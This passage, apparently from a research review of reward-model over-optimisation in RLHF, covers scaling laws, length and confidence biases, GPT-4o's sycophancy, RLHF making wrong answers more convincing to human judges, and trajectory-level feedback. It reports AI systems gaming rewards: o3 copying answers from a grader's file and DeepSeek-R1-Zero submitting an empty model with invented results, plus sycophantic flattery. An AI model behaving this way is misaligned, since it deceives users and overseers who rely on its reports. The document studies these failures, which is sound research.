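Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Best-of-n only selects among the starting policy's outputs, so its KL grows roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and without a penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this KL may come from changes in wording that affect neither the reward model's score nor true quality.

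When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had found that, at the same average reward-model score, human raters judged PPO and best-of-n summaries to be of similar quality, but the PPO policy had moved further from its starting point. A KL limit measured for one method therefore shouldn't be used for the other.

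### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger reward models allowed more useful optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, both α and β changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, they could hold α constant across all sizes, so the benefit of a larger reward model came entirely from a lower β.

The KL at which the gold score peaks depends exponentially on β, so a small change in β can move it a long way. If α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to about 20 and raises the best gold score from 1.36 to 1.79. These values are only illustrative, but because of this sensitivity, a stopping point measured for one reward model can be badly wrong for another. The reinforcement-learning runs used no KL penalty, except in a separate test where adding one did not measurably improve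 the gold score at a given KL.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance on held-out pairs. Guessing gives a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons reduced it only to 0.686. Adding new comparisons helped more than training longer on the same ones. Four passes over the same 2,000 reduced the loss to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

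Larger reward models didn't cross the threshold much earlier than smaller ones. Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be peculiar to their setup. The 2,000-comparison threshold doesn't apply to every task, since the simulated robot in Christiano and colleagues' work learned its backflip from 900 comparisons.

There was also weak evidence that two reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss with more parameters or more data. That would make held-out loss more useful than Gans's example suggests. But these reward models all had the same architecture and learned from the same kind of data, so they may have had similar errors.

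Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger one exploited a proxy's errors sooner. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The result held for proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters, but two policy sizes aren't enough to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues add that their policies weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their laws may not hold for policies that are.

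### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for how α and β change with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask more directly how much true reward can improve given M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats.

In their model, each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The base policy knows nothing about the rewards, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy sees the comparisons and earns μ + Δ. Aouad and colleagues prove that

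$$\Delta\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The attainable gain therefore grows like the square root of the smaller of K and log M. The proof derives one limit on the gain from K and another from log M.

The limit from K uses a standard inequality. If Q is the old distribution and P the new one, the average of any quantity f under P is at most KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[e^f]. In other words, a policy can't favour responses with a high f without moving away from Q. Now let f = t(R − μ), where R is the reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Rewards under the base policy are normally distributed, so the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

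$$\Delta\ \le\ \frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

The limit from M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one earns μ on average. Any gain must come from compared responses that also suit the prompt, of which there are at most 2pM on average. Even a policy that knew all their true rewards could only pick the best one. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average. Repeating the argument with t for a random number of suitable responses gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

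Suppose that p is 1% and there are 100,000 comparisons. Then 2pM is 2,000, the data can support about 7.6 nats, and the gain is at most 3.9σ. With a million comparisons, the data can support about 9.9 nats and the gain is at most 4.5σ. Ten times more data therefore adds log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats and raises the limit on the gain by 14%. For best-of-n, 2.3 nats corresponds to ten times as many drafts. Doubling the 3.9σ limit would take about 800 trillion comparisons.

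Even 2.3 nats may be an overestimate. To show that gains of this order are achievable, Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset that compares every pair within a fixed set of responses. Ranking m responses this way takes about m²/2 comparisons, so M comparisons are enough to rank only about √(2M) responses. With ten times as much data, one can rank about 3.2 times as many responses, which adds only 1.15 nats. The law has the same form when the labels contain Bradley–Terry noise, but the guaranteed gain is smaller and it may take more data for the pattern to become clear.

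### Testing the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the law that concerns data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A fixed policy wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 300 separate pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, adding whole prompts at a time. For each proxy, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score on 128 new prompts.

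For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the curve a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The results were similar when a reweighting of the sampled responses that approximates KL-penalised reinforcement learning replaced best-of-n. When Bradley–Terry noise flipped about a third of the labels, the √(log M) curve still explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variation.

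This is good evidence that the benefits of more data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root. A curve in log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy and did slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) differs from a straight line in log M by at most about 4% of the total rise. However, with noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured the square root for both larger proxies.

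The experiment also didn't test how the limits from K and M combine, because it used the best n for each proxy. It used no human raters and trained no policies. On all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores weren't normally distributed, with a longer tail of low scores than of high ones. The law still fitted well, so it may not depend heavily on the assumption of normality.

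### Why the bound stays level when measured quality falls

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score falls once optimisation passes a certain point. Aouad and colleagues' bound instead rises until K reaches log(1 + 2pM) and then stays level as K increases further.

The two results are compatible because the bound describes the best that any policy could do with a KL of *at most* K. If the limit is 10 nats, the best policy may have a KL of only 6 when the data don't support going further. Best-of-60,000 can't hold back in this way because it always chooses the draft with the highest proxy score, however unreliable that score is.

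Whether further optimisation lowers true quality also depends on the proxy. To show that the gains are achievable, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that scores each response at its expected true reward given the data. A response that the data give no information about gets a score of μ, so optimisation does not push the policy towards it. With this proxy, a policy's average score always equals its average true reward, so raising the score also raises the true reward.

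A trained reward model has no such guarantee. If it overrates unfamiliar responses, as Gans's model did with C, the gold score falls further and further below the bound. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM), but nobody knows p for a real dataset, and with a poor proxy the gold score could peak at a much smaller K, so developers still have to find the turning point by measuring quality.

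### What a gold model can't show about people

Unlike people, a gold model gives consistent answers. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) tested whether this matters by training 7-billion-parameter models on feedback from three sources: people, a varied group of 13 simulated raters with added noise, and GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt. With the first two, the share of responses that raters preferred to those of a comparison model rose and then fell as optimisation continued. With GPT-4's feedback, it didn't fall. A developer relying on the GPT-4 result would have trained for much too long and wrongly concluded that best-of-1,024 was much better than PPO.

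GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three people 68% of the time, slightly more often than another person did, but it was more consistent than people were. Single GPT-4 judgements differed from GPT-4's own majority only 10% of the time, while single human judgements differed from the human majority 35% of the time. *AlpacaFarm* suggests that people's inconsistency makes the reward model worse and so contributes to over-optimisation. Inconsistency can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell even though their gold model was perfectly consistent. It may make true quality start to fall earlier, in which case experiments with noise-free gold labels would make long training look safer than it is.

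People also find optimised responses harder to compare. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, two raters judging pairs of summaries from a supervised model agreed about 71% of the time. For pairs from the model trained with human feedback, they agreed about 60% of the time, give or take about 6 points. The reward model's agreement with raters fell from 70% to 62%. A noise-free gold model gives a definite label even to pairs on which people would be almost evenly split.

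A gold model is itself a reward model trained on a limited set of comparisons, and its scores may become unreliable far from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues caution that their results might not transfer to real raters because reward models' scores may be substantially correlated. Their models were all based on GPT-3, so the gold model and the proxies could share some weaknesses. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by using a gold model from the Llama family and proxies from the Qwen family. But if a response exploits a weakness that the gold model and the proxy share, the experiment will still record it as an improvement, even if people would think it worse.

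## Where has exploitation of reward models been seen in practice?

Outside experiments with gold models, researchers can't plot the reward model's score against the true reward, so they usually look for a behaviour that became more common during training and then try to trace it to the reward model. The behaviour with the strongest evidence is writing long answers.

### Longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three datasets, and the models' answers grew longer on all three. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes determine the preferred answer. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each pair, with instructions that made one of them worse.

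| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues grouped responses by length into 20-token ranges and compared reward scores before and after training within each range. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain came from higher scores at the same length. That figure is based on few comparable responses, because the trained model's answers were rarely as short as the original model's. With a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

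The win rates are how often simulated raters preferred the trained model's answers to the supervised model's. In the last row, the reward depended only on how close an answer was to a target length, yet it worked about as well as the learned reward.

The simulated raters weren't just choosing longer text, however. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone wrote 118 tokens on average. Choosing the longest of eight drafts from the supervised model gave longer answers, averaging 141 tokens, but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

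Singhal and colleagues also looked for the part of the pipeline that made answers longer. Changes to PPO, such as a stronger KL penalty, often shortened the answers, but they were still longer than the supervised model's. The reward model was a more likely cause. On WebGPT, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, although the longer answer won only slightly more than half of the human comparisons. When they balanced the comparisons by length, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing, which suggests that length accounted for much of what it had learned.

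This is good evidence that the reward model caused the longer answers, but weaker evidence that those answers were worse. The longer answers usually won, though the simulated raters may also have had a length bias.

Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model chose between an incorrect answer of about 184 words and a correct one, which was either about 171 words long or padded to about 477. A reward model that ignored length would choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. The oldest of the five did little better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias, choosing the correct answer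 less often when it was padded. A developer who checks only whether answers are getting longer would miss a policy that exploits this newer bias.

### Shorter answers with more confidence

Penalizing long answers during training can also make another fault worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an 8-billion-parameter reward model. In some runs, they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change.

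They trained four policies at each strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty triggered the change. The reward model's role is less certain. Fein and colleagues tested the same reward model separately and found that, like the other four reward models, it usually scored a wrong answer higher when the answer was direct than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Sounding confident may therefore have been another way to raise the score once length was penalized. But expressions of doubt also add length, so the penalty could have removed some of them directly. Comparing runs with and without the penalty can't distinguish between these explanations.

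### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

*Sycophancy* is a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. To test reward models for it, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's message. They used only questions on which the reward model had scored the right answer highest without a suggestion. When the suggested answer was wrong, the five reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. One model, from the Allen Institute for AI, favoured the suggested answer in 99.6% of cases when it was right and 58% when it was wrong.

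Training on these scores would reward a policy for agreeing with mistaken users. Fein and colleagues didn't examine how far policies learn such biases during training, so the percentages don't show how often a finished chatbot would agree with mistaken users.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and it became noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to reduce the effect, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

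According to the later account, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes of ChatGPT users. It also changed the use of memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The votes probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

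OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs on fixed sets of prompts before release, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, although OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small share of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it.

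The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because OpenAI's usual measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of feedback that the update rewarded. Approval could rise even if the answers had only become more agreeable. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

The case shows that a sycophantic model can pass a major developer's tests, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't report results for a model trained with the other changes but without the votes, or explain how it turned the votes into a reward. Users voting on answers to their own questions is also different from raters comparing answers, so the case doesn't show that ordinary RLHF would have had the same effect.

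### Wrong answers that convince people

Sycophantic answers appeal to users who already hold a view. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF also makes wrong answers more convincing to people looking for mistakes.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a long story by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. One version of the model was trained with a reward model based on human judgements of such arguments, and the other with a general reward model based on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the second task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise.

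Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering judged the answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run it on their own tests. Both groups judged outputs for 250 problems from before and after training, without knowing which model had produced them, and earned more for correct judgements.

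| | Story questions, specific reward model | Story questions, general reward model | Programming, two simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The share of outputs that were actually correct hardly changed. The percentages for wrong outputs cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of the failed problems can't explain the increase. The judges also put in at least as much effort on the later outputs. They used the full three minutes on the story questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs written after training.

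After training, the model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed all the judges' own tests. When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward instead, the model's mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the reward caused the effect.

### The dispute over the experiment

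Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the code made the story experiment unrealistic. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 during training. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received the question, the options and the argument, but none of the story. The policy therefore had little opportunity to become more accurate, and the reward models could score an argument on whether it sounded plausible but not on whether it was true.

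They reran the version with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

The rerun doesn't show which change made the difference. When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and the written reasoning but again cut the story short for the policy and hid it from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the score rose. The missing information therefore can't fully explain the original pattern, although they say elsewhere in the critique that it does. They also reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study, so they haven't shown that the improved model would mislead people less.

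Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*. They say that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. The second point is reasonable, since many raters work under such limits. But a policy can't answer more accurately if its input leaves out the relevant passage. The original paper doesn't mention this and presents its set-up as standard practice.

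The story results are therefore good evidence that people accept more wrong answers after a model trains on a reward that can't check the facts, but they don't show much about how often this happens when both models have the information they need. The programming results are less affected. The experiment's code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if this explained most of the effect.

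### When a program gives the reward

The reward in the programming experiment came from two simple *programmed tests*, not a learned reward model. The tests gave definite, correct results for what they checked, but a program could pass both without solving the problem. A learned reward model, by contrast, can be wrong about the quality it is meant to estimate, especially for unfamiliar responses.

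Learned rewards remain in use alongside newer kinds. Wang and colleagues distinguish rewards learned from people's preferences, rewards from AI judges, and rewards from programs that check mathematics or code. AI judges reduce the need for human labels, but a policy can learn to exploit their biases too. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, says models that use software tools are typically trained with both RLHF and checkable rewards, and Fein and colleagues still call RLHF popular in 2026. OpenAI's account of ChatGPT's training in 2025 also describes a mixture but doesn't give the weight of each signal. These descriptions don't show how much each laboratory relies on learned rewards.

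Models can also exploit a program used in place of a reward model. Thaman gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 realistic computing tasks with shortcuts available. In one task, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to search a large log file, but instead copied the answers from a file meant for the grading software. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that would check its work and saw that the program never opened the trained model the task asked for. It submitted an empty file in place of the model, along with invented results.

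The share of runs with such exploits ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but relies less on reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, but the two models' later training differed in other ways too. The benchmark measures how finished models respond to flawed tests, so it doesn't show which training rewards led to the exploits.

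Programmed tests have a practical advantage: developers can often close a loophole once they find it. Stricter checks and tighter limits on file access reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without significantly reducing success on the tasks. When the tasks were made harder and the same loopholes were left open, the rate rose for every model. The two Claude models with no exploits on the standard tasks had rates of 1.8% and 1.2% on the harder ones, though neither increase was statistically reliable on its own.

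## What changes when people compare whole trajectories?

When o3 copied its answers from the grading software's file in Thaman's benchmark, the copying didn't show in the answers. A rater who saw only the final output would have had no reason to mark it down, because the fault was in the earlier steps.

Raters who compare full conversations, robot runs or agent runs can see those steps, as well as consequences that a rater of single responses would have to guess. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that asks for more details instead of answering. Whether asking helps depends on what the user says next and how the chatbot uses it.

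The drawback is that each judgement now covers many actions, so the rater says which run was better but not which step made it better. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the problem of working this out *credit assignment*.

### One comparison, two explanations

Suppose a rater compares two runs by an agent that prepares tax returns, and prefers run A.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
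| Run A | Asks about residency | Looks up the rule | Fills in the form |
| Run B | Guesses the residency | Relies on memory | Fills in the form |

One possible reward gives 1 point for asking, and another gives 1 point for looking up the rule. Each gives nothing for any other step. Under either reward, run A totals 1 and run B totals 0, so Bradley–Terry predicts that raters will choose run A 73% of the time, and the comparison fits both rewards equally well.

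Suppose a deadline leaves the agent time for only one step before it fills in the form. The best step is to ask about residency under the first reward, but to look up the rule under the other. The comparison gives no reason to choose between them.

More varied data would help distinguish the two rewards. If a rater compared a run that asks but relies on memory with a run that guesses but looks up the rule, the first reward would predict a 73% chance of preferring the run that asks, and the second a 27% chance. But if every run either asks and looks up the rule or does neither, even a million comparisons won't distinguish them.

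### What unlimited comparisons could reveal

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what would remain unknown if raters compared every possible pair of trajectories infinitely often. If the raters follow Bradley–Terry exactly, their choices reveal the reward of every step the agent can reach, except for changes of the form

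$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Φ gives each state a number, which must be 0 in states that end the episode and the same in every starting state. This change, called *potential shaping*, moves reward between steps. For example, let γ = 1 and let Φ be 1 in the state where the agent has just learned the user's residency, and 0 elsewhere. Asking about residency then earns 1 point more and the next step earns 1 point less, so the total stays the same.

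Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, so comparisons that cover enough different trajectories can identify the best policy without determining exactly how much credit each step deserves. However, they don't constrain the reward for steps the agent couldn't reach when the data were collected. If developers later give the tax agent a tool for transferring money, the old comparisons alone can't determine how the reward model will score its use.

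The result also depends on raters making mistakes exactly as the Bradley–Terry model describes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) gives an example in which the rater instead always chooses the higher total reward. A safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The risky action is better on average, by 0.5, but if the prize were 9, the safe action would be better. The rater ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the comparisons can't show which action is better.

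A Bradley–Terry rater's occasional errors would reveal the difference. The rater would prefer the safe outcome to the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize were 11, and about once in 8,100 if it were 9. Unlimited data would be enough to measure this difference, but real datasets are unlikely to repeat one comparison often enough.

### Do raters add up the rewards?

When researchers apply Bradley–Terry to trajectories, they normally assume that raters respond to the sum of the step rewards. Knox and colleagues argue that this describes people poorly, especially when they judge clips that end before the task is finished.

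Suppose a robot starts five steps from a goal and loses 1 point for every step until it reaches it. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away from it. Both clips total −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that raters will be evenly split, but most people would surely prefer the first clip.

Knox and colleagues propose that raters respond to *regret*, the amount of future reward that the agent's choices gave up:

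$$\mathrm{regret}(\tau)=\sum_{h}\big[V^\star(s_h)-Q^\star(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\mathrm{regret}(\tau_2)-\mathrm{regret}(\tau_1)\big)$$

V* is the expected total reward from a state if the agent acts perfectly from then on, and Q* is the expected total if it takes a particular action first and then acts perfectly. Each step towards the goal has a regret of 0, while each step away has a regret of 2, because the robot wastes that step and needs another to return. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of raters will prefer the first clip.

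If nothing in the environment is random, the two models make identical predictions for complete trajectories with the same start. They differ again when outcomes depend partly on chance. If an agent installs untested code and it happens to work, the good result counts in the agent's favor under the summed-reward model, but the decision still counts as a mistake under the regret model. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their instructions.

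To test the models, the researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare the movements of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks had smaller effects. After the researchers removed people who misunderstood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained. On held-out choices, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the observed choice. The regret model predicted people's choices better than the summed-reward model did, but neither predicted them well.

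Reward functions learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often when there were fewer than about 100 preferences. With 180 or more, both models gave near-optimal policies, although the regret model usually did slightly better. This evidence comes from one small task in which the researchers had taught people the rewards. The regret model assumes that raters can recognise good decisions, which is harder to believe when they are judging an agent in a field they don't know.

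*Contrastive Preference Learning*, a method built on the regret model, trains a policy directly from comparisons. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) starts from the *advantage* of an action, Q* − V*, which is its regret with the sign reversed. In a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied, the advantage can be replaced by the log-probability of the action. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) gives the version with a reference policy:

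$$A^\star(s,a)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi^\star(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

The method adds up these terms over each trajectory, puts the difference between the two sums into the logistic formula, and adjusts the policy to make the raters' choices more likely. It needs no reward model or reinforcement learning. Suppose α = 1 and each trajectory has two steps. A policy that doubles the probability of both preferred steps and halves the probability of both rejected ones assigns the rater's choice a probability of 94%.

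Credit assignment is still a problem. Making one preferred step four times as likely and leaving the other unchanged gives the same prediction as making both twice as likely. Only other comparisons, or how the policy generalises, can favour one solution over the other.

### When is one judgement per run enough?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that when a fixed dataset covers individual states and actions well, learning from each trajectory's total score doesn't require vastly more data than learning from a score for every step.

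For example, a robot might pass ten obstacles in a corridor, going left or right around each and then returning to the middle. The data come from a policy that chooses at random, and the evaluated policy always goes left. At each obstacle, the evaluated policy goes left twice as often as the random policy, so the coverage ratio is 2. Over whole trajectories, the ratio is 1,024, because the evaluated policy always goes left all ten times, while the random policy does so only once in 1,024 runs on average.

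Jia and colleagues show that the smaller ratio is the one that matters. If a reward model fitted to N observed totals estimates the value of a policy π as Ĵ(π), its error satisfies, up to a constant,

$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\ \lesssim\ H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}$$

J(π) is the true value, C_sa is the largest coverage ratio for any state and action, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The candidates must include the true reward.

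The proof works because different trajectories pass through the same states. The robot is back in the middle of the corridor after the fifth obstacle, and the data combine many different first halves with many different second halves. If a reward model overrates the first five turns of a trajectory and underrates the last five, the errors can cancel in that trajectory's total but show up when either half is combined with a different one. For nearly all the totals to be right, the model's reward for each half must therefore be nearly right, apart from a constant added to one half and subtracted from the other.

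This argument helps much less with language models than with a robot whose state is its position. If a language model's state contains all the text so far, as it usually does, two different histories never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states and actions then essentially becomes coverage of whole trajectories.

When raters compare trajectories instead of giving numerical totals, the bound also gains a factor of V e^{2V}, where V is the largest possible total reward. This factor is about 7 when V is 1 and about 110,000 when V is 5. Jia and colleagues attribute the exponential growth to the Bradley–Terry model itself. When totals are far apart, raters almost always pick the same winner, so it is hard to estimate the size of the gap from their choices.

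Jia and colleagues also analyse a way to recover scores for individual steps. A developer lets some policy continue many times from a given point in a run and records how often it succeeds. If the success rate is 60% on average from that point but 80% after the agent asks about residency, asking has an advantage of 0.2. They prove that maximising the advantages under any fixed policy also maximises the original reward, but that using the raw success estimates (80% in this example) as step rewards can give a worse policy. The approach requires a reliable check of the final result and the ability to restart a run partway through, which isn't possible in a real conversation.

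### When totals hide what the agent needs to know

An agent that collects its own data can face more serious problems. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that such an agent can learn efficiently from totals or from Bradley–Terry comparisons if *coverability* is small and the agent's candidate functions can represent the rewards and future values. Coverability is the coverage ratio that the best possible dataset would achieve against every policy under consideration.

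Without small coverability, the gap can be very large. Chen and colleagues construct a family of two-step problems in which the learner already knows how the environment works and the rewards depend on d unknown numbers. The number of episodes needed grows at most roughly as d² when the learner sees a reward for each step, but exponentially in d when it sees only the total.

This can happen when the rewards for the two steps cancel for almost every choice. The agent can use the separate rewards to improve its choice, but the total stays flat until the agent happens to try something close to the best choice. Comparisons don't remove this difficulty, since they contain less information than the totals.

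Chen and colleagues also find a problem with fitting a reward model first and then exploring as if it were correct, as ordinary RLHF does. An early mistake can keep the learner in a region where new data never correct the mistake, and in the worst case no amount of data is enough. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward model and the estimates of future value together, favouring combinations that predict high reward and still fit the data. For general problems, this joint search takes a lot of computation.

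### Whole conversations in practice

Lang and colleagues tested trajectory comparisons on conversations in which language models played a teacher and a student. The student had a preferred way of learning, such as class discussion, which the teacher had to discover. Google's Gemini Ultra compared conversations and chose the one with better teaching. For the baseline, a judge compared two possible replies at one turn and considered how each would affect the rest of the conversation.

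With Gemini Ultra as the judge, RLHF trained on whole conversations beat RLHF trained on single turns in 55% of comparisons when the teacher had 770 million parameters, and in 82% when it had 3 billion. Lang and colleagues' own algorithm learns to predict which of two conversations will be preferred, rather than fitting a reward, and trains the policy to beat its own current version. It beat whole-conversation RLHF in 71% of comparisons at the smaller size and 86% at the larger.

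In a second baseline, the conversation continued to its end from each of the two possible replies before the judge chose between them. In tests with a smaller judge, this worked no better than judging the replies on their own. Lang and colleagues suggest that these continuations become out of date as the policy changes, because the new policy would have continued the conversation differently.

They also trained a simulated car dealer to get high prices. Their algorithm, which learned from comparisons, scored 58.6 on average, about the same as the 58.4 scored by ordinary reinforcement learning, which learned from the prices themselves. The simulated rater followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so this result shows how much an ideal rater's comparisons can convey, but not how much real people's comparisons would.

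The teaching results have a similar limit. Gemini Ultra both supplied the training labels and judged the main comparison, so exploiting its biases would have counted as an improvement, as with a gold model.

### Can raters judge a long run?

The summed-reward model implies that longer trajectories are easier to judge. If one agent earns 0.1 more reward than another on every step, the model predicts that a rater will prefer the better agent about 52% of the time after one step, 73% after ten, and more than 99.99% after 100.

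People who skim a long record are likely to do much worse. Suppose one step out of 100 makes one run better, and the rater reads ten steps at random and guesses if they miss the important one. They will pick the better run just 55% of the time. Neither Knox and colleagues' study with a grid nor Lang and colleagues' study with short lessons tested how well people or models judge agent runs of this length. There is still reason to worry, because in Wen and colleagues' experiment even people who had three minutes to check one answer accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF.

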